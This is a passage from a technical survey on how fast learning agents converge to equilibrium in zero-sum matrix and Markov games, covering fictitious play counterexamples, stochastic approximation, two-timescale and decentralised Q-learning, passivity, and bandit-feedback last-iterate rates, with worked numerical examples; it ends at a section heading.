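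In rock-paper-scissors, playing in discrete rounds leaves a much larger gap than continuous time does. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes what happens when both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order: they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After 900 rounds they have changed action 29 times and played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the averages have a gap of 0.044, about 20 times the 0.0022 that continuous time gives. The number of changes grows as √n, where n is the number of rounds, so the gap shrinks only as 1/√n.

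Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play achieves this 1/√n rate in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof implies a much weaker bound of n^(−1/(m+k−2)), where m and k are the numbers of actions available to the two players. With ten actions each, halving the guaranteed gap takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds under Robinson's bound, whereas it would take four times as many under Karlin's rate.

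The conjecture is now known to be false, even in its weaker form. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the strong form, in which an adversary breaks ties. In its game, the row player earns 1 for matching the column player's choice among k actions and 0 otherwise, and the gap can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/k). This slow rate depends on the adversary, because *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved Karlin's rate for a class that includes this game when the players break ties in a fixed order.

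Wang then disproved the weak form with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round, yet the gap shrinks only as n^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. In phase k, play stays in one copy for on the order of k² rounds, then moves to the next. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, best responses change less and less often as play continues. Here the links between copies cancel earlier progress, so each phase has as many changes as if the players had just started. After K phases, play has lasted on the order of K³ rounds and the best action's total score has reached order K². The gap is proportional to the score divided by the number of rounds, which is of order 1/K, or n^(−1/3).

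Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, repeat this kind of construction to build, for every k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at exactly the rate n^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With 20 actions the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds. Therefore, no fixed power of n gives a convergence rate that holds for all zero-sum games. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

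Karlin's rate holds in some classes of games, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start alike and break ties in the same way, but no one has characterised all the games where it holds. It is also unknown whether convergence in games with k actions per player can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows when the players break ties in a fixed way. Abernethy and colleagues' exponent shrinks roughly as 1/√k, while Robinson's shrinks as 1/k.

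Markakis and Santorinaios avoid the slowdown by choosing, in each round, the step that makes the gap as small as possible, subject to a small minimum step. They prove a 1/T rate with a constant that depends on the game. The minimum matters because in rock-paper-scissors the best step can be zero, which leaves the method stuck at a tie. In their runs without a minimum, only rounding errors got it moving again. Choosing the step requires both players' strategies and the payoff table, so this is a way to compute equilibria rather than a rule for independent agents.

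### Following a differential equation through noise

Learners that sample their actions receive noisy payoffs. Stochastic approximation compares such a learner with the differential equation that describes its average movement. The update has the form

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + γₙ(F(zₙ) + Uₙ),

where z contains both players' strategies or estimates, F is the average update, γₙ is the step size and Uₙ is noise that averages zero given the past. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, extended the method to systems that can move in several directions from the same point, as a player can when two best responses tie.

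The usual conditions are that the step sizes γₙ add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number. The sum of the steps measures time in the differential equation. If γₙ = 1/n², the sum is about 1.64, and a learner may stop before it gets near equilibrium. If γₙ = 1/n, the sum grows without limit, but slowly, since each extra unit of time takes about 2.7 times as many rounds as the one before.

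The condition on the squares controls the noise. Noise with variance σ² shifts z in round n by an amount with variance γₙ²σ². For γₙ = 1/n, the shifts from all rounds after round N have a total variance of about σ²/N, which goes to zero as N grows, so late noise can't move play far. If the noise is bounded, as it is when payoffs are bounded and the learners see every action's payoff, step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n, also work.

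Under these conditions, and if z stays bounded, the noisy path follows solutions of the differential equation with an error that vanishes over any fixed stretch of time. Benaïm and colleagues prove that the path's long-run positions form an "internally chain transitive" set, meaning that one can get from any point of the set to any other, without leaving it, by following the differential equation and making arbitrarily small jumps. If a Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibria and decreases along solutions everywhere else, such small jumps can't undo the decrease, so all the long-run positions must be equilibria. If an equilibrium attracts only nearby paths, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) guarantees convergence only with positive probability, provided the learners always have some chance of getting close to the equilibrium.

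In matching pennies, the theorem doesn't determine whether two gradient learners settle, circle or wander within a disc around the equilibrium. The differential equation moves the pair of strategies in circles, and small jumps lead from any circle to the next, so the whole disc is chain transitive. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

If the step size doesn't shrink, noise keeps a learner moving around the equilibrium, even when the solution of the differential equation goes straight to it. In the simplest case, the update is z ← z + γ(−z + U), where the noise U has variance σ², and the long-run variance of z is γσ²/(2 − γ). With σ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the typical distance from equilibrium is 0.23, and making the step 100 times smaller reduces that distance only about tenfold.

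Overshooting has the same effect even without noise. Hofbauer and Sorin study a version of fictitious play that gives older rounds less weight, so the step size levels off instead of shrinking to zero. If forgetting is slow enough, play ends up arbitrarily close to the equilibrium set, but the set itself is generally unstable. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) that constant steps are nevertheless common in practice because learning with shrinking steps can become extremely slow.

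### Fast and slow learning

If one quantity changes much more slowly than another, the fast one settles where it would if the slow one were frozen. The proof can then track the slow one alone. This requires the ratio of the slow step size to the fast step size to go to zero. With step sizes of n^(−2/3) and 1/n, for example, the fast step is ten times the slow one after 1,000 updates and 100 times after a million.

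Suppose that Odd learns quickly in matching pennies and Even learns slowly. For any fixed strategy x that Even plays, Odd finds its best response, which leaves Even with a payoff of −|x|. Even slowly improves this payoff and so converges to x = 0, its equilibrium strategy. But Odd has no single best response at x = 0, so the argument proves convergence only for Even.

Gradient play has the same problem. If both players take small steps, with Odd's 100 times as large as Even's, and clip their probabilities at 0 and 1, the widest lasting orbit keeps x within 0.1 of zero, while Odd swings between always playing heads and always playing tails. If Odd instead uses a smoothed best response, which varies continuously with x, both players settle.

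Each player can also learn at both speeds. In the learning rule that Ozdaglar and colleagues review for Markov games, each agent updates its beliefs about the opponent quickly and its estimates of long-run payoffs slowly. Each state then looks like a fixed payoff table, and the beliefs follow best-response dynamics. However, the agents update their payoff estimates separately, so the two sets of estimates may not add up to zero, and the earlier derivation of dV/dt = −V no longer applies.

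*Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) uses a modified Lyapunov function to prove convergence even when the two agents' payoff estimates don't sum to zero. Let the mismatch δ be the largest amount by which their estimates for the same pair of actions fail to cancel. Under the fast dynamics, the sum of the payoffs that the two agents expect from their best responses drops to λδ or less, for any λ > 1. The slow update multiplies this sum by the discount factor γ, so the next mismatch tends towards at most γλδ. Since λ can be chosen below 1/γ, the mismatch shrinks to zero and the estimated game becomes zero-sum in the limit. The proof assumes that play visits every state infinitely often, and it doesn't give a convergence rate. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) uses a more general Lyapunov function that also allows the agents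 to have different step sizes.

### Maps that shrink distances

A contraction is a map that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying it repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same fixed point at a geometric rate. Shapley used a contraction in 1953 to find the values of a two-player zero-sum Markov game. His map takes a guess for the value of each state. For each state, it builds a payoff table from the immediate payoffs plus γ times the guessed value of the next state, then replaces the guess with the value of that table. If no entry in a table changes by more than some amount, the table's value doesn't either, so each application of the map multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

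For example, in the version of matching pennies where a match on heads pays 3, the value is 1/3. If the players repeat the game forever with γ = 0.9, the map is v ← 1/3 + 0.9v and the fixed point is 10/3. If v starts at 0, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 iterations.

This is a method for computing values, since each step requires solving a zero-sum game fully. An independent learner would replace that solution with its own best response to what it believes about the opponent. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that the resulting map need not be a contraction, which is one reason they need two timescales.

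Monotonicity is a similar property for strategies instead of values. Let F(z) be the list of both players' payoff slopes at the joint strategy z. A game is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and all z and z′,

⟨F(z′) − F(z), z′ − z⟩ ≤ −μ‖z′ − z‖².

If both players follow their slopes in continuous time, the left-hand side is the rate at which half the squared distance between two runs changes. The distance between any two runs therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). An equilibrium is itself a run that doesn't move, so every run converges to it.

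In matching pennies, F(x, y) = (y, −x), and the left-hand side is zero for every pair of points. Lotidis and colleagues call such games null-monotone, and all zero-sum games with a payoff table are of this kind. In these games the distance between runs stays the same, so play goes in circles. The penalty of strength τ from the previous section makes the game strongly monotone with μ = τ, so play settles.

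Lotidis and colleagues show that persistent noise widens the difference between strongly monotone games and games that rotate like matching pennies. They compare one zero-sum game of each kind, in which strategies can be any real numbers and players follow continuous gradient play with random shocks of size σ. In the strongly monotone game, with μ = 1, play ends up at a typical distance σ from equilibrium. In the rotating game, the mean squared distance grows by 2σ² per unit of time without limit. With σ = 0.1, play in the first game settles at a typical distance of 0.1, while play that starts at equilibrium in the second reaches a typical distance of 1 after 50 units of time. From that distance, the expected time for play to get any closer to equilibrium is infinite.

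### Freezing policies in phases

Another way to deal with a changing opponent is to keep its policy fixed for a while. In decentralised Q-learning, which Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel introduced in 2017, all agents keep their policies fixed during a long phase, apart from occasional random actions. Each agent then faces a fixed environment, so ordinary Q-learning estimates its payoffs accurately. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is no longer a best response either switches to one or, with some probability called inertia, keeps its current policy.

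If the estimates are accurate, the next joint policy depends only on the current one and on chance, so the joint policies form a Markov chain with finitely many states, one for each combination of deterministic policies. An equilibrium in which each agent has a single best response is an absorbing state, because either agent would do worse by changing its policy alone. The proof then only has to show that the chain can reach such an equilibrium from any joint policy.

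If two players both want to match but one has chosen heads and the other tails, then without inertia both will switch in every phase and never match. With inertia of 1/2, each phase has a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them switches, which makes them match. The probability that they still mismatch after ten phases is below 0.1%.

The argument works for "weakly acyclic" games, in which every deterministic joint policy can reach a deterministic equilibrium through some sequence of single-player best responses. Games in which all agents have the same payoff are weakly acyclic. Matching pennies isn't, because it has no deterministic equilibrium. At each pair of actions, exactly one player gains by switching, so best responses cycle through all four pairs forever.

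Arslan and Yüksel's version needs all agents to change policies at the same times. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes this requirement by keeping the learning rate constant. If an opponent changes its policy after an agent has updated an estimate 1,000 times, a plain average still gives the outdated data half the weight after another 1,000 updates. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, that weight drops below 1% after 90 updates. Inertia also helps, because it creates long periods in which nobody changes policy. With suitable settings, the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired, again only in weakly acyclic games. In other games, Yongacoglu and colleagues expect the same approach to show that play reaches a set of policies that best responses never leave, though it may keep cycling within that set.

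### Learning as a feedback loop

Control engineers treat learning in a game as a feedback loop, in which the learners turn payoffs into strategies and the game turns strategies into payoffs. They call a system passive if it can't put out more energy than it has taken in. Connecting two passive systems in a loop can't create growing oscillations, and if one of them also loses energy, any oscillations generally die out.

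Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, apply this to continuous-time multiplicative weights. The ordinary rule scores each action by its running total of payoffs. They add a second term to the score, the output of a linear filter applied to the payoffs. If a payoff oscillates at frequency ω, the complex number g(iω) describes the size and timing of the filter's response. The filter is passive if the real part of g(iω) is never negative, so the response is never more than a quarter of a cycle out of step with the payoff.

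Matching pennies shows why timing matters. Near equilibrium, deviations grow or shrink as e^(st), where s satisfies

1 = i(1/s + g(s))

or the same equation with −i. Without a filter s = i, and the pair circles. With a weak filter s ≈ i − g(i), so the orbit shrinks if the real part of g(i) is positive and grows if it is negative.

The paper gives the example g(s) = 1/((s + 1)(s + 2)), which smooths payoffs twice and so delays them. Its real part is negative at frequencies above √2, so it isn't passive. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, this filter still makes the pair spiral slowly inward. If the payoffs double, the players circle faster, so the filter's response comes too late and the pair spirals outward.

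In "contractive" games, which meet the monotonicity condition with μ ≥ 0, a strictly passive filter was already known to stabilise any isolated equilibrium that uses every action. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove conversely that for any filter that isn't passive, there is a strictly contractive game with three actions whose equilibrium is unstable under that filter. A designer who knows only that the game is contractive therefore has to use a passive filter to guarantee stability.

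They also show that, for some equilibria, no stable filter of this kind makes play converge. Suppose that near equilibrium a small shift towards some mix of actions makes that mix more profitable by λ > 0 times the size of the shift. The growth rates s of deviations then satisfy 1 − λ(1/s + g(s)) = 0. The left-hand side is large and negative for s just above zero and approaches 1 for large s, so it equals zero at some positive s, and deviations grow at that rate. Such a λ exists when both players want to match each other's actions, but not at a fully mixed equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

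A learner can avoid this limit by gradually forgetting its scores, but it then settles at a quantal response equilibrium. If the score follows dz/dt = −az + kp, where p is the payoff, then at the resting point no action can earn more than (a/k) ln d above the average, where d is the number of actions. With three actions and k/a = 10, this bound is 0.11. Raising k/a improves accuracy, but stability is guaranteed only when k/a is small enough for the game. All these stability results assume continuous time and a starting point close to equilibrium.

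The table compares the seven methods.

| Method | What it shows | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed regrets | average strategies converge, with a rate | zero-sum game, low regret for both players | doesn't cover current play |
| Lyapunov function | the strategies or averages it tracks converge | a quantity that falls along every path | a continuous-time rate may not hold in rounds |
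| Stochastic approximation | noisy learners end up where the differential equation leads | shrinking steps, bounded play, noise that averages zero | no rate, and no answer if the equation circles |
| Two timescales | slow and fast quantities converge in turn | step ratio going to zero, a fast part that settles | no rate, and the fast player may keep moving |
| Contraction or strong monotonicity | values or current strategies converge geometrically | discounting with solved stage games, or μ > 0 | plain payoff-table games have μ = 0 |
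| Frozen phases | current policies reach equilibrium with high probability | weakly acyclic game, inertia, accurate estimates | can't reach mixed equilibria |
| Passivity | current strategies return to equilibrium after a small disturbance | contractive game, strictly passive filter | continuous time, local only |

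## How fast can agents settle when each sees only its own payoffs?

Under bandit feedback, the players' average strategies can approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2) over T rounds. But *The Harder Path* proves that when the agents don't see each other's actions, no learning rule can guarantee that the duality gap of their current strategies shrinks faster than about T^(−1/4).

The table converts such rates into numbers of rounds, ignoring constants.

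| Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/2) | 100 | 10⁴ | average strategies |
| T^(−1/3) | 1,000 | 10⁶ | best possible for the expected current gap |
| T^(−1/4) | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | best possible for the current gap with high probability |
| T^(−1/5) | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | best proved by 2025 for playing a running average |
| T^(−1/8) | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | best proved by 2023 with high probability |

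### A signal that fades near equilibrium

The proof uses a small game in which each cell gives the probability that Row loses a point to Column.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row: 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Row doesn't know whether the small number ε is positive or negative. Column's equilibrium strategy is an even mix either way, but Row's is to choose action 1 about 51.5% of the time when ε = 0.01 and about 48.5% when ε = −0.01. If Row plays an even mix, the gap is at least 0.005 in both games.

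Row can learn the sign of ε only from its results with action 1, because ε doesn't affect action 2. If Column plays action 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, Row's action 1 loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε. This probability differs by 4δε between the two games, so Row needs on the order of 1/(4δε)² tries of action 1 to tell them apart.

| Column's probability of action 1 | Row's losses with action 1 if ε = 0.01 | If ε = −0.01 | Tries needed, roughly |
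|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.67% | 67.67% | 2,500 |
| 60% | 53.13% | 53.53% | 62,500 |
| 51% | 50.31% | 50.35% | 6.25 million |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Row learns less about ε as Column gets closer to an even mix. Suppose Column's distance from an even mix shrinks as t^(−a). The sum of the squared distances over T rounds then grows as T^(1−2a), and Row's evidence about ε is proportional to ε² times that sum. Row therefore can't detect an ε smaller than about T^(a−1/2), and its part of the gap stays at about that size. For example, if Column converges as t^(−1/3), Row can converge no faster than T^(−1/6). The two rates are equal at a = 1/4, which gives the T^(−1/4) bound.

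The theorem assumes only that Row never sees Column's actions, so it holds even if the players share random numbers before they start. The constant in the bound is just 1/236, so the theorem doesn't rule out a gap of 0.01 after a few rounds. It does show that halving the gap eventually takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for averages.

The exponent also depends on how heavily occasional bad rounds are weighted. Suppose Column plays action 1 with certainty in a random fraction t^(−1/3) of rounds and is almost exactly at equilibrium in the others. Row can then detect an ε of about T^(−1/3), and the expected gap is also about that size. But the gap is large whenever Column plays action 1 with certainty, so the root-mean-square gap shrinks only at a rate of about T^(−1/6). *The Harder Path* proves the T^(−1/4) limit for the root-mean-square gap and a T^(−1/3) limit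 for the expected gap.

### Rules that reach the limit

The same paper gives two rules that reach these rates, up to logarithmic factors. Under the first, the players explore in round t with probability 1/√t, by playing one more round of an ordinary no-regret bandit rule. In all other rounds they play the average of the bandit rule's strategies so far. They learn only from the exploration rounds, which number about 2√T after T rounds (about 20,000 in 100 million), so the average has a gap of order T^(−1/4).

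Both players have to explore in the same rounds, because the average approaches equilibrium only if they use their no-regret rules against each other. They coordinate by sharing a random number before play begins, which agents with no contact couldn't do. The rule also relies on computing averages, which last-iterate methods are supposed to avoid.

The second rule uses an entropy penalty of fixed strength τ. Each agent estimates its losses by dividing the loss it observes by the probability of the action it took. If an action has a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 10%, the estimate is 5 in a tenth of rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5. After t rounds the strategies are within about 1/(τ√t) of the penalised equilibrium, and the penalty adds an error of about τ. The two errors are about equal after T rounds if τ is about T^(−1/4).

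The players therefore need to know T in advance. Ignoring constants, if they plan for 100 million rounds, the bound is about 0.1 after a million rounds and too loose to be useful for the first 10,000. With constants, the bound for two actions each is about 7.1 × T^(−1/4), so a guaranteed gap of 0.01 takes about 250 billion rounds. Shrinking τ during play is the obvious remedy, but *The Harder Path* could not prove that it works, because the entropy-penalised equilibrium can approach an equilibrium strategy too slowly when that strategy leaves some action unused.

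In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) solved both problems by changing the penalty to the log-barrier, −Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i. This penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

The change matters because rare actions produce very large estimates. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes an action that has probability 0.001 and loses one point. Its estimate of the loss is 1,000. Under the entropy version, the update multiplies the action's probability by e^(−10), or about 0.00005, so one bad result nearly eliminates the action. The log-barrier update changes 1/p instead, and multiplies the probability by only 1/1.01. (Both figures leave out the final rescaling.)

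With these steadier updates, the agents can reduce the penalty roughly as t^(−1/4) and the learning rate as t^(−3/4). Fiegel and colleagues prove that the gap then shrinks as t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, at every round with high probability. The players don't need to share a random number or fix the number of rounds in advance. The same rate holds for games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker, although each update must then revise the strategy for the whole game tree.

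The proof does not specify the constants, which Fiegel and colleagues expect to be large in theory but reasonable in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, calculates that the proof gives a bound of about d²t^(−1/4) for d actions per player. With ten actions each, this bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 10¹⁶ rounds, even before constants are included. The bound for the rule with a planned end grows only as d^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, so the d² may come more from the proof than from the difficulty of the problem.

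### If the agents see each other's actions

If Row sees Column's action after each round of the small game above, it can count its losses separately for the rounds in which both players chose action 1. It loses 65.7% or 67.7% of those rounds, depending on ε, and this difference stays the same however close Column is to an even mix. Players who use every action often enough can estimate each cell of the table to within about T^(−1/2) and then solve the estimated game.

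It is hard to use every action often enough without playing badly. Hait and colleagues analyse a simple rule that mixes the best strategy for the estimated table with some uniformly random play, and they can guarantee only T^(−1/4) for it. Unlike a single agent choosing among slot machines, the players also can't simply drop actions that look bad. The next table gives Row's losses, where ε is small, positive and unknown.

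| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row: 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row: 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

If both players choose action 3, the gap is 2ε. But to measure ε, one player has to choose action 2 while the other chooses action 3, and the gap is then above 1.

Hait and colleagues divide play into epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, both players use the previous epoch's results to estimate the payoff table, add a log-barrier penalty and solve the resulting game. They play that solution until the epoch ends, so they use only 24 strategies in ten million rounds. The penalty prevents any action's probability from growing by more than a factor of 16d from one epoch to the next, so the players never rely heavily on an action they have hardly tried. With high probability, the current gap is at most of order d²/√t at every round, up to logarithmic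 factors.

In simulations of two security games, with 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 actions, this method beat five other rules over ten million rounds. Four of those rules ignore the opponent's actions, so the fairest comparison is with the fifth, the simple rule with random exploration.

Zhang improves the bound to about √(d/t), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. For ten actions each and a gap of 0.01, this reduces the number of rounds from 10⁸ to 10⁵, ignoring constants. But the constants are large. With two actions each and 95% confidence, the first phase of Zhang's method lasts at least 4.8 million rounds, after which the method guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.625, out of a possible 2.

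### Learning over many states

In a Markov game, agents also have to learn what each state is worth, which depends on how both will play later. In the results below, each agent sees the current state, its own action and its own payoff, but not the opponent's action.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) gives a guarantee for agents that play in episodes. After each episode, both agents use their own rewards to estimate which changes to their policies would help, and take a small step in that direction. They also choose some actions at random. The guarantee requires the game to have at least some fixed chance of ending at every step. It also requires episodes to start in enough different states, often enough, that a player can respond well to any opposing policy without spending most of its time in states where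 episodes rarely start.

One agent has to learn much more slowly than the other. For a target accuracy of ε, the learning rates are proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow agent and ε⁶ for the fast one. At ε = 0.1, this makes the slow agent's steps about 30,000 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. The agents have to agree in advance which of them is slow. After a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, the slow agent's policies are, on average over the run, within ε of optimal against the worst opponent. A policy picked at random from the run is therefore good in expectation, but the last one may not be. The theorem guarantees nothing about the fast agent's policies.

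Sayin, Zhang and colleagues removed the unequal roles in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021). Their agents don't need to know that the game is zero-sum, or even that there is an opponent. In each state, an agent estimates the value of each action and plays a smoothed best response to those estimates. It separately estimates the state's value and updates that estimate more slowly, as in the two-timescale rules described earlier.

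In Sayin and colleagues' method, when an agent updates its estimate for the action it took, it divides the step size by that action's probability, up to a maximum step of 1. An action taken 1% of the time thus gets a step up to 100 times larger, and all the estimates move at the same average speed. This addresses the lag in rarely updated estimates that made Goll and colleagues' Q-learners oscillate. Sayin and colleagues prove that play converges to equilibrium with probability one, but they don't say how fast.

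In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave a convergence rate for doubly smoothed best response, in which each agent takes a small step towards a smoothed best response instead of jumping to it. The agents learn with the state values fixed, then update the values and repeat. According to the comparison in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026), the expected gap of the final policies shrinks as t^(−1/8) after t steps of play. This rate requires settings chosen for the planned length of the run. It also requires that the expected time to reach any state be bounded under every pair of policies, and that no pair of deterministic policies lead play through the states with a fixed period.

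Also in 2023, Cai and colleagues proved a bound on the gap that holds, with high probability, at every step of a single unbroken run. They, too, assume that the expected time to reach any state is at most L. Their bound shrinks with time as t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0, but grows with L as L^(2+1/ν). With ν = 1, the rate is t^(−1/10) and the bound grows as L³. Choosing ν = 0.1 improves the rate only to t^(−1/9.1), while the bound grows as L¹². At the t^(−1/10) rate, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10²⁰ steps, ignoring constant factors.

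In October 2026 Zhang improved the rate to t^(−1/4) under the same assumption and with the same information. A repeated matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound also applies here, and no rule of this kind can achieve a better exponent.

### How Zhang separates estimating values from changing them

In a Markov game, the payoff table the agents face at each state changes whenever their estimate of the next state's value changes. In Cai and colleagues' method, the same value estimates have to average out noise and change slowly enough for the policies to keep up, but slower updates also mean the estimates take longer to converge.

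Zhang's agents keep two numbers for each state s. The first, z(s), is a fast average of recent results. The second, w(s), is the value that the payoff tables use. Learning proceeds as follows, with γ for the discount factor and r for the reward to the first player:

1. The agents hold w and the penalty strength τ fixed until play has left every state at least once.
2. After each move from s to a next state s′, they compute Y = (1 − γ)r + γw(s′). If γ = 0.9, r = 1 and w(s′) = 0.6, then Y = 0.64.
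3. Each agent updates its policy at s, using Y − w(s) as its signal and a log-barrier penalty. It also keeps every action above a minimum probability.
4. They move z(s) a fraction κ of the way towards Y.
5. Once play has covered every state, they move each w(s) towards z(s) by β times the difference, counting no more than τ of that difference. They then reduce τ, more slowly if z and w are still far apart.

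If w(s) = 0.5, z(s) = 0.64 and τ = 0.05, the agents cap the difference of 0.14 at 0.05, so w(s) rises by 0.05β. A large error in the values therefore can't suddenly change the tables. Waiting for every state also matters, because otherwise the table at a rarely visited state could change many times between visits.

The step sizes make the three kinds of learning run at different speeds. Let θ be the penalty strength relative to the range of the signal. The policy's step is κ multiplied by a factor proportional to θ, and β is the policy's step multiplied by the same factor. At θ = 0.01, the averages move at least 100 times faster than the policies, which move at least 100 times faster than the values in use. When w moves by up to βτ towards its target, the target moves by at most γβτ because future values are discounted, so the error still shrinks.

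The rate also follows from these step sizes. The gap is proportional to τ, apart from logarithmic factors. Late in learning, β is proportional to τ⁴, and each pass through all the states reduces τ by a fraction proportional to β. Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many passes in total, so the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4).

The full bound shows how much the other quantities matter. If the players have A and B actions, a gap of g takes about

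(A + B)⁴(L + 1) / ((1 − γ)⁹g⁴)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two actions each, γ = 0.9 and L = 9, a gap of 0.1 takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, even though total payoffs in this game can be as large as 10. The discount factor alone contributes a factor of a billion.

| Result | What the guarantee covers | Rate | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | the slow agent's policies, on average over the run | polynomial | agreed fast and slow roles |
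| Sayin and colleagues | play in the limit | none given | slower updates for state values |
| Chen and colleagues | the final policies, in expectation | t^(−1/8) | bounded time to reach every state, no fixed period |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | every step, with high probability | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | bounded time to reach every state |
| Zhang | every step, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | bounded time to reach every state |

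### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

The last three results require every state to be reachable under every pair of policies, including policies that no sensible player would use. In a contest over a network, the intruder could choose never to attack, so the assumption fails unless something outside the players' control can lead to the state in which the intruder controls the main server. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of moving play to one of 100 states at random. Then L is at most 10,000. Zhang's bound on the number of steps is proportional to L + 1, so it is about 1,000 times larger with L = 10,000 than with L = 9.

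The rules also store a table with a separate policy or set of estimates for each state. In Zhang's method, the values in use change only after play has visited every state, so a game with a million states needs at least a million steps for each change. Neural networks avoid such tables by sharing parameters between states, but an update in one state then changes behaviour in others, which the proofs don't account for. Sayin and colleagues mention one algorithm, by Guo and colleagues (2021), that has finite-sample guarantees with function approximation, which replaces tables with a fitted formula or network. The algorithm uses nested loops and different rules for the two agents, so they have to coordinate.

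Convergence to equilibrium also requires both agents to run the prescribed rule. Zhang's agents start from the same values of z, w and τ, and they know how many actions the opponent has. They also know the game is zero-sum, so each can recover the other's reward from its own. They therefore compute identical estimates throughout without communicating. Two separately designed agents wouldn't normally match this closely.

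Zhang and Sayin and colleagues also prove that their rules are "rational", meaning that an agent learns to play a best response if the opponent's policy settles. Convergence alone doesn't guarantee this. In matching pennies, an agent that always chooses heads or tails with equal probability is at equilibrium when it plays a copy of itself. But it isn't rational, because it earns nothing on average against an opponent that settles on heads, whereas a best response would win every round.

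In Zhang's case, rationality holds whatever rule the opponent uses, as long as the opponent's policy converges and the assumption about reaching every state holds. There is no bound on how long the agent takes to find the best response, and rationality guarantees nothing if the opponent keeps changing its policy.

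## What happens when the game itself changes over time?

The guarantees so far assume fixed payoffs. In practice, payoffs may drift, follow a daily cycle, or jump when a defender patches a server. Each change can move the equilibrium, as it did earlier when Even's payoff for a match on heads rose from 1 to 3. If such changes continue, the players can't converge to a single point and can at best stay close to the moving equilibrium.

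### How far behind do the players fall?

Suppose the equilibrium moves a distance v each round, and learning removes a fraction κ of the players' distance from it. The two effects balance when the players are v/κ behind, so faster learning reduces the lag but also makes the players more sensitive to noise. The table shows this tradeoff for a learner that moves a fraction γ of the way towards a noisy reading of its target each round, with noise of variance 1 and v = 0.001.

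| Learning rate γ | Lag | Typical error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The best rate here is about 0.016. A rate of 1/n in round n works well for a fixed target but fails for a drifting one. The learner then plays the average of all past readings, so its lag keeps growing and is always about half the distance the target has travelled.

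In a zero-sum game, the lag also depends on the direction of the drift. Let the payoff be (x − c)(y − d), with an equilibrium (c, d) that moves a distance v each round. Extragradient players with η = 0.1 circle the equilibrium and close only 0.5% of their distance to it per round. If the equilibrium drifts in a straight line, they lag by only about 10v, because most of the shifts cancel over a full turn. If it circles in step with the players, each shift adds to the last, and the lag grows to about 200v, where the 0.5% closed each round equals v.

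Continuous gradient play has no damping, so an equilibrium that moves in sync with the players drives them away without limit. If the equilibrium circles at the same rate and in the same direction as the players, with a radius of 0.01, players who start at the centre of the circle are a distance of 1 from the centre after 100 units of time. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) reports that synchronisation has this effect in periodic games.

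### A payoff that changes sign every round

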